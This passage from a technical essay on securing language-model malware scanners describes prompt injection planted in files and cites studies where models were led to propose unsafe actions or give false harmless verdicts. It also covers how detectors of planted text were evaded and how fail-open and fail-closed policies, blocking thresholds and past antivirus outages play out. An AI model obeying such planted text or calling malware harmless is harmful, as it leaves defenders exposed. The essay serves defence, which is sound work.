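A defender could split a long file into pieces and keep the worst verdict, as *More Is Never Less* does with pieces of text. The 6.3 MB script would need 17 pieces to fit the smallest context window in Cloudflare's test. If each piece of a harmless file had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the whole file would have about a 16% chance of being flagged. Splitting also separates code that makes sense only when read together, and it lets the attacker decide how many pieces the defender has to pay to analyze.

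### Treating file text as evidence

Fetterman mainly advises building analysis systems that treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as instructions. The simplest way is to put the file in a clearly marked section of the prompt and tell the model not to obey anything in it. This helps, but it still relies on the model to treat the marked text as evidence.

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested two language models that could propose actions for analysis tools to carry out. Each model was given 20 small programs in matched versions, with and without planted text meant to make it propose an unsafe action. Without any protection, the models proposed an unsafe action in 35 of the 40 cases with planted text, and never for the clean versions. Presenting the file's text only as data reduced the number to 15.

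A check outside the model then blocked all 15 of these proposals and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst. The check controlled which actions the system could take, so it worked whether or not the planted text had persuaded the model. This is a strong result for agents that can run commands or change files, but it doesn't prevent wrong verdicts, since a model needs no permission to describe malware as harmless in a report.

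A system can also accept a false claim because it counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose a program contains text naming a capability it doesn't have. One tool lists the text as a string, a decompiler shows it in the code, and a summary repeats it. A system that requires several pieces of evidence for each claim might count these as three, although they all come from the same text, which the attacker controls.

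Santos-Grueiro compared two rules for counting the records that support a claim. The first counted each record separately and accepted 23 of 40 false claims. The second grouped records by their origin in the file before counting, and it accepted none of the false claims and all 40 properly supported ones. In another test, with 16 more programs and three real analysis tools, the first rule accepted all 32 false claims when the tools' results were combined, and the second rejected them all. In the eight programs checked with one tool at a time, no false claim gained enough support to pass. Adding tools can therefore make a report look better supported without adding any evidence.

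All of these programs were artificial, and their makers knew where each piece of text came from. Real malware could contain misleading material in several unrelated places, and grouping does not prove that the remaining sources are independent. The study also did not test agents that choose their own steps over a long investigation.

### Checking the model's claims against rules

Another approach is to let the model describe the evidence but leave the verdict to fixed rules. In MARS, the model writes a list of claims about a program, such as that it uses suspicious system functions or contains network addresses. It assigns each claim a category and a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

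> *S* = Σ *w* × *m*

where *w* is a fixed weight for the claim's category and *m* is a multiplier that rises with severity from 0.55 to 1.5.

Suppose a model makes a claim about suspicious functions (weight 2.2) with severity 4 (multiplier 1.25), and one about a network address (weight 1.0) with severity 2 (multiplier 0.75). The score is (2.2 × 1.25) + (1.0 × 0.75) = 3.5. For one of the models, GLM-5.2, a score of at least 3.025 counted as suspicious and at least 6.05 as malicious, so this program would raise an alert. An analyst could see exactly which claims caused the alert.

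The rules still depend on the model's output. MARS gives signs of harmlessness a weight of −1.5. If planted text led the model to add one such claim with severity 3 (multiplier 1.0), the score would fall to 2.0 and the program would pass. A linear classifier with negative weights has the same weakness. Removing the negative weight would prevent this, but planted text might still lead the model to omit a claim or lower its severity.

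Choi compared the two methods on 1,195 programs, about half of them malicious, and gave each model the same evidence both times. The models were more accurate when they gave the verdict directly:

| Model | Accuracy, direct verdict | Accuracy, claims scored by rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 86.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8% | 85.3% |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9% | 85.2% |
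| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 90.6% |

These figures cover only the programs for which both methods gave a usable answer. The collection was also fairly easy to classify. A conventional classifier that used only the processor type and four simple facts, such as file size and whether the file had a signature, did slightly better on Windows programs than the language models did on average when giving a direct verdict. High accuracy here is therefore not good evidence that the models understood what the programs do.

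Rules did not reliably protect against planted text either. Choi inserted instruction-like text into the evidence for malicious programs and found no clear change in average detection, whether the model wrote claims for the rules to score or gave a verdict directly. But the results with claims differed widely between models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28 of the 44 malicious programs that had raised an alert no longer did after the insertion, compared with 5 of 75 with Gemma4-31B and 0 of 64 with GLM-5.2. Removing telltale items such as network addresses from the evidence lowered detection more overall, by 29.2 percentage points with claims and 10 with direct verdicts.

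Keeping the claims lets a company revise a decision later. Choi recalculated 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including 2,366 from two models that their provider had since withdrawn. If analysts discover that attackers have been exploiting one category of claim, they can change its weight and rescore old files without paying for another model call. A company could use the direct verdict for detection and store the claims for later review, although Choi did not test that combination.

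### Detecting the planted text

If a file contains instructions to an AI scanner, the defender has a reason to examine it, whatever the model concludes. Cisco Talos applies this idea in a tool called CAIRN, which searches file metadata for traces of such instructions. Fetterman argues that the text is always detectable because the model must be able to read it to act on it.

Calling planted text "detectable" is too optimistic if that means software can reliably recognise it. In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, Crawford and McClure (2026) tested two detectors on 20 programs with planted text. One looked for a fixed formatting pattern, and a small formatting change hid all 20 programs from it. The change made the planted text less effective, but the text still fooled one model with 8 programs and another with 10.

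Their second detector, a trained neural network, caught all 20 programs both before and after the change. In a separate test it found every malicious text, but one in six of the texts it flagged was harmless. It did less well on decompiled code, flagging 15 of the 24 relevant functions.

Crawford and McClure then let the attacker adapt to the neural network. When the network checked only the list of text strings from each program, all 20 programs got past it and still fooled the language model. When it checked the decompiled code, 13 of the 20 did. A learned detector for planted text can itself be evaded. The experiment was small and used simple programs, so the exact rates matter less than the drop in the network's performance from a fixed attack to an adaptive one.

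Detecting text that looks like instructions to a model also produces false positives, because chatbots, AI agents and security teaching materials can legitimately contain it. It makes more sense to treat such text as one reason to examine a file further than to block every file that contains it.

### When the model gives no answer

Cohen and the security company Zscaler both advise that a scanner should never count a refusal as a pass. It should send the file to other checks, such as conventional static analysis or a sandbox. The Shai-Hulud sample had other signs of malware that were easy to find. The package claimed to contain only type definitions, which describe data and have nothing to run, yet it started a program during installation. A rule could flag that mismatch without using a model's output.

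The same procedure should cover every other failure to get a verdict, including timeouts, files truncated to fit the context window and answers that the software can't read. Truncated files are the easiest to overlook because the model may return a confident verdict on the part it received, so the software has to record that it truncated the file.

Failures are common enough to plan for even without an attack. At the 0.34% rate in Choi's study, a service that scans 100,000 files a day would get no usable answer for about 340 of them. An attacker can add thousands more by copying a refusal trigger into harmless files. If every such file goes straight to a person, an attacker can easily flood analysts, so automatic checks should come first. A second model may also help, since several models in JFrog's test read the file that others refused.

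## What should a security system do when its detector may be wrong?

A security system has to allow or block a file even when its detector has crashed, timed out or abstained. It also has to act on verdicts that may be wrong. Hardening a model reduces its errors, but the harm from the remaining errors depends on how the system responds to the model's output.

### Failing open and failing closed

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, describe two ways for a security device to fail. A device that fails open leaves the network available but unprotected, while one that fails closed protects the network by cutting off access. They expect a good firewall to fail closed. A network monitor that only examines copies of the traffic can't do this because it doesn't control the traffic, so an attacker who crashes or overloads it can attack the rest of the network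 unobserved.

A file scanner fails open if it delivers files that have no verdict, and fails closed if it blocks them. An attacker who can cause the failure may benefit from either policy:

| What the attacker causes | If the scanner fails open | If the scanner fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| An error, with a malformed file | Malware in the file gets through, and so may other files if the whole scanner crashes | A crash blocks everyone's files |
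| A timeout, with files that are slow to examine | Malware gets through unexamined | Harmless files caught in the queue time out and stay blocked |
| A refusal, with planted text | Malware containing the text gets through | A harmless document containing the text stays blocked |

Security guidance tends to favour failing closed. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* classifies failing open as a software weakness, and *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security system for language models, fails closed by default. But a failure of this kind can still damage part of the system, according to NIST's glossary entry *fail secure*. A hospital that can't open any patient records because its scanner has crashed may be worse off than one that runs without scanning for an hour.

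Security systems also fail without an attacker. On 18 August 2026, faulty updates made Microsoft Defender crash during scans. ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft Defender va in crash durante le scansioni* (2026) reports that the protection service sometimes stopped briefly before restarting. Microsoft fixed the problem with another update, according to SC Media's *Microsoft Defender bug causing crashes resolved*.

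Either policy works only if the system notices that the detector has failed. *Silent Blindness* (2026) describes several kinds of faults in hardware malware detectors. Some produce malformed output, which a simple check can catch. Others make the detector miss malware or raise false alarms, and "silent" faults do not noticeably change either error rate. A successful evasion attack causes no error message, so the system needs a way to decide how far to trust a verdict that looks normal.

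### When is blocking worth the cost?

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends choosing whichever decision has the lower expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that a file is malicious, *M* the cost of missing malware and *B* the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless file. Allowing the file has an expected cost of *pM*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is therefore better when

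> (1 − *p*)*B* < *pM*

Adding *pB* to both sides gives *B* < *p*(*B* + *M*), so the system should block when

> *p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

Suppose missing a malicious file does 100 units of harm. Wrongly blocking an ordinary download might do 1 unit, because the user can usually wait or find another copy. The system should then block the download if its chance of being malicious is above 1/101, or about 1%. Wrongly blocking a production database that a company needs to serve its customers might do 100 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 100/200, or 50%. If each has a 5% chance of being malicious, the system should block the download but not the database.

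A threshold of 1% means blocking many files that are probably harmless. Elkan gives a similar example, in which a bank reasonably refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, since fraud would cost the bank much more than annoying a customer.

The rule assumes that blocking real malware costs nothing. This is reasonable for a download, but taking a database offline interrupts work whether or not the database is infected. If a correct block costs *K*, the threshold becomes *B*/(*B* + *M* − *K*). With all three costs at 100, the threshold is 100%, so blocking never reduces the expected cost. The 50% threshold is right only if *M* is the extra cost of a miss compared with a correct block.

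Even a correct block can disrupt legitimate software. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that Windows updates in April 2026 blocked a driver with a serious security flaw, and several backup programs that relied on it could no longer open their backup images properly.

The same rule can help a company choose between failing open and failing closed. Suppose a mail scanner breaks down for an hour, during which 10,000 attachments arrive, ten of them malicious. Without verdicts, *p* is 0.1% for each attachment. At the costs for ordinary downloads, delivering them all costs 1,000 units and blocking them all costs 9,990, so failing open costs less. But if an attacker caused the breakdown and sends another 200 malicious attachments during it, *p* rises to about 2%. Delivering everything then costs 21,000 units, so failing closed costs less.

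### When an attacker can change the probability

A detector's score is not necessarily a probability. The example of Elkan's method in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, requires a calibrated model and representative data. If a model is calibrated, about 1% of the files it gives a 1% probability of being malicious are malicious.

Even without an attacker, training data can make a detector's probabilities much too high. Many malware detectors learn from collections in which about half the files are malicious. If such a detector gives a file a 99% chance of being malicious, but only one in a thousand files is malicious in use, Elkan's correction for this difference reduces the probability to about 9%. A 9% chance is still enough to justify blocking a download, but not blocking the production database.

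An attacker can make the corrected probability wrong too. Suppose five of every 1,000 downloads with a certain score have usually been malicious, so *p* is 0.5% and the system allows them. An attacker who learns this can disguise 50 more malicious files to get the same score. Now 55 of 1,050 files are malicious, or about 5%, but the system still uses 0.5% and allows them all.

The attacker can also push *p* the other way. If 60 of 100 past alarms on databases were genuine, the system estimates *p* at 60% and blocks the database. The attacker then plants suspicious text in 400 harmless databases, so that only 60 of 500 alarms are genuine. The true probability is now 12%, well below the threshold, but the system still uses 60% and keeps blocking. In both cases a sound rule gives the wrong result because the estimate of *p* is wrong.

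The company could recalculate *p* from recent files, but it would have to learn their true labels first, and the attacker could change tactics in the meantime. It can also use evidence that is harder to manipulate, such as whether a program has run on the company's computers for years. If *p* remains uncertain, it makes sense to choose a response that does limited harm when the estimate is wrong.

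### Two accidents

Elkan's rule treats each decision separately, but security products often make the same mistake on many computers at once. The two cases below were accidents, not evasion attacks, so they show how much harm a security product can do but not how easily an attacker could cause it.

On 21 April 2010, McAfee released an antivirus update that wrongly flagged svchost.exe, a program Windows needs to run, as a virus on computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a US government alert, says that the product's attempt to clean the file caused a "denial-of-service condition". Some computers restarted repeatedly and others lost their network connection, according to Krebs on Security (2010). In *Follow-up*, Jason (2010), an IT worker, counted thousands of affected computers in one organisation.

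Many companies distributed McAfee's updates with a central management tool, which probably spread the faulty update faster. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* points out that the tool could not undo the damage because the affected computers had lost their connection to it.

CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024 made more than 8 million Windows computers restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update contained new rules for spotting suspicious behaviour. One rule compared a 21st input with a specific value, but the software supplied only 20 inputs, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. This was not a false positive, because the software crashed before it could classify anything.

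Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because their rules accepted anything in the 21st field. The program that checked updates before release also expected 21 inputs, so it approved the faulty update. The rules were separate from CrowdStrike's machine-learning models, so a more accurate classifier would not have prevented the outage.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that were already crashing. CrowdStrike could not report until 29 July that the number of its Windows installations online was back to about 99% of its level the week before the update.

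### Responses that can be undone

A security system can respond to a suspicious file in several ways, which differ in how easily people can reverse a mistake:

| Response | Harm if the file is harmless | How to undo it | Risk if the file is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | An analyst loses time | Close the alert | The malware runs until someone acts |
| Delay | The user has to wait | Release the file | The malware gets through if the delay ends without a verdict |
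| Isolate the computer | Its users and services lose the network | Reconnect it | The malware can still damage that computer |
| Quarantine the file | Programs that need it stop working | Restore the file, if the computer still works well enough | Other parts of the malware may keep running |
| Delete the file | The data is lost | Restore a backup, if there is one | Analysts lose evidence, and other parts may keep running |

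If the company can restore a wrongly quarantined database within minutes, *B*, the harm from a wrongful block, might fall from 100 units to 5. The threshold would then fall from 50% to about 5%. The system could act on weaker evidence, but an attacker would also need less evidence to trigger a quarantine. The company should therefore test how long restoration takes before lowering the threshold.

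A quarantine can be reversed only while the computer can still receive and apply the correction. On 30 April 2026, a Defender update wrongly flagged two DigiCert root certificates, which Windows uses to decide which websites and programs to trust. Defender quarantined them, which could have caused browser warnings and stopped legitimate software from passing its signature checks, according to *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026). A later update restored them. On 4 May, Hanspal (2026) told customers in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* that they only had to make sure Defender was up to date.

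McAfee also quarantined a file by mistake, and many computers could not work normally without it. ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010) describes a repair tool that looked for a spare copy of the file on the computer and, if there was none, restored it from quarantine. Keeping the file in quarantine made it possible to restore, but did not prevent the outage.

Automatic deletion is the riskiest response. It can destroy databases, as described earlier, and *Aikido* (Yair, 2022) found that an attacker could make six of eleven security products delete the wrong files.

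### Safeguards and the openings they leave

An allowlist is a list of files that the system should not block. If McAfee's product had checked for exact copies of Windows system files before acting, it would probably have left svchost.exe alone. A list of exact digital fingerprints is hard to abuse, but someone has to update it whenever a program changes, and it is useless for a database that changes every minute. Broader exemptions need less upkeep, but malware can imitate the exempted files, as happened with Cylance and Defender.

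A stricter kind of allowlist blocks everything that is not on it. *Spotlight on security*, by the antivirus testing organisation AV-Comparatives, warns that this stops malware but also causes many false positives. New and uncommon programs are affected most, because nobody has added them to the list yet.

Requiring two detectors to agree before blocking a file can prevent false alarms if they err independently. If each wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files, both will flag only one in a million harmless files. But this also makes evasion easier, because malware only has to get past one detector. If each misses 7% of malware, the system will miss about 13.5%.

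Antivirus products often don't reach their verdicts independently. AV-Comparatives describes a "snowball effect" in which one product wrongly flags a program and others copy the detection. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reports that in March and April 2013, an unknown party sent VirusTotal about 300 harmless files containing fragments of malware signatures, apparently to probe this weakness. Many vendors shared the files and wrote signatures for them. One of Microsoft's automatic signatures then matched clean code, and a partner had a false positive from a copied signature. A second opinion is therefore more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as a sandbox run instead of another vendor's verdict.

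A limit on automatic actions can stop a mistake from spreading. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up* includes one report of 3,700 files quarantined on just over 100 computers after an earlier faulty McAfee update. Requiring approval after the first 50 quarantines for the same supposed virus would have kept nearly all of those files in place.

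An attacker can use up such a limit with decoys before sending the real malware. Ptacek and Newsham described a version of this in 1998, in which fake attacks fill a router's list of blocking rules until it has no room for more. Separate limits for each type of detection make this harder. When the system reaches a limit, it could also hold new files briefly instead of letting them through, so that the attacker only causes a delay.

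Vendors can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it in stages. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of computers first and watches for crashes and sudden increases in false positives before sending the rules to more computers. Customers can also choose when and where to receive updates. Those who receive an update last are safer from faulty rules but stay exposed to new attacks for longer.

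Human review is most useful before an action that is hard to reverse, such as deleting a database. It is too slow to be the only protection against malware that can do damage in minutes. For example, the system could isolate a suspicious workstation automatically but ask a person before taking the production database offline. The company must also decide in advance what happens when nobody answers in time. Otherwise, an attacker who floods the reviewers with alerts can again force the system to fail open or fail closed.
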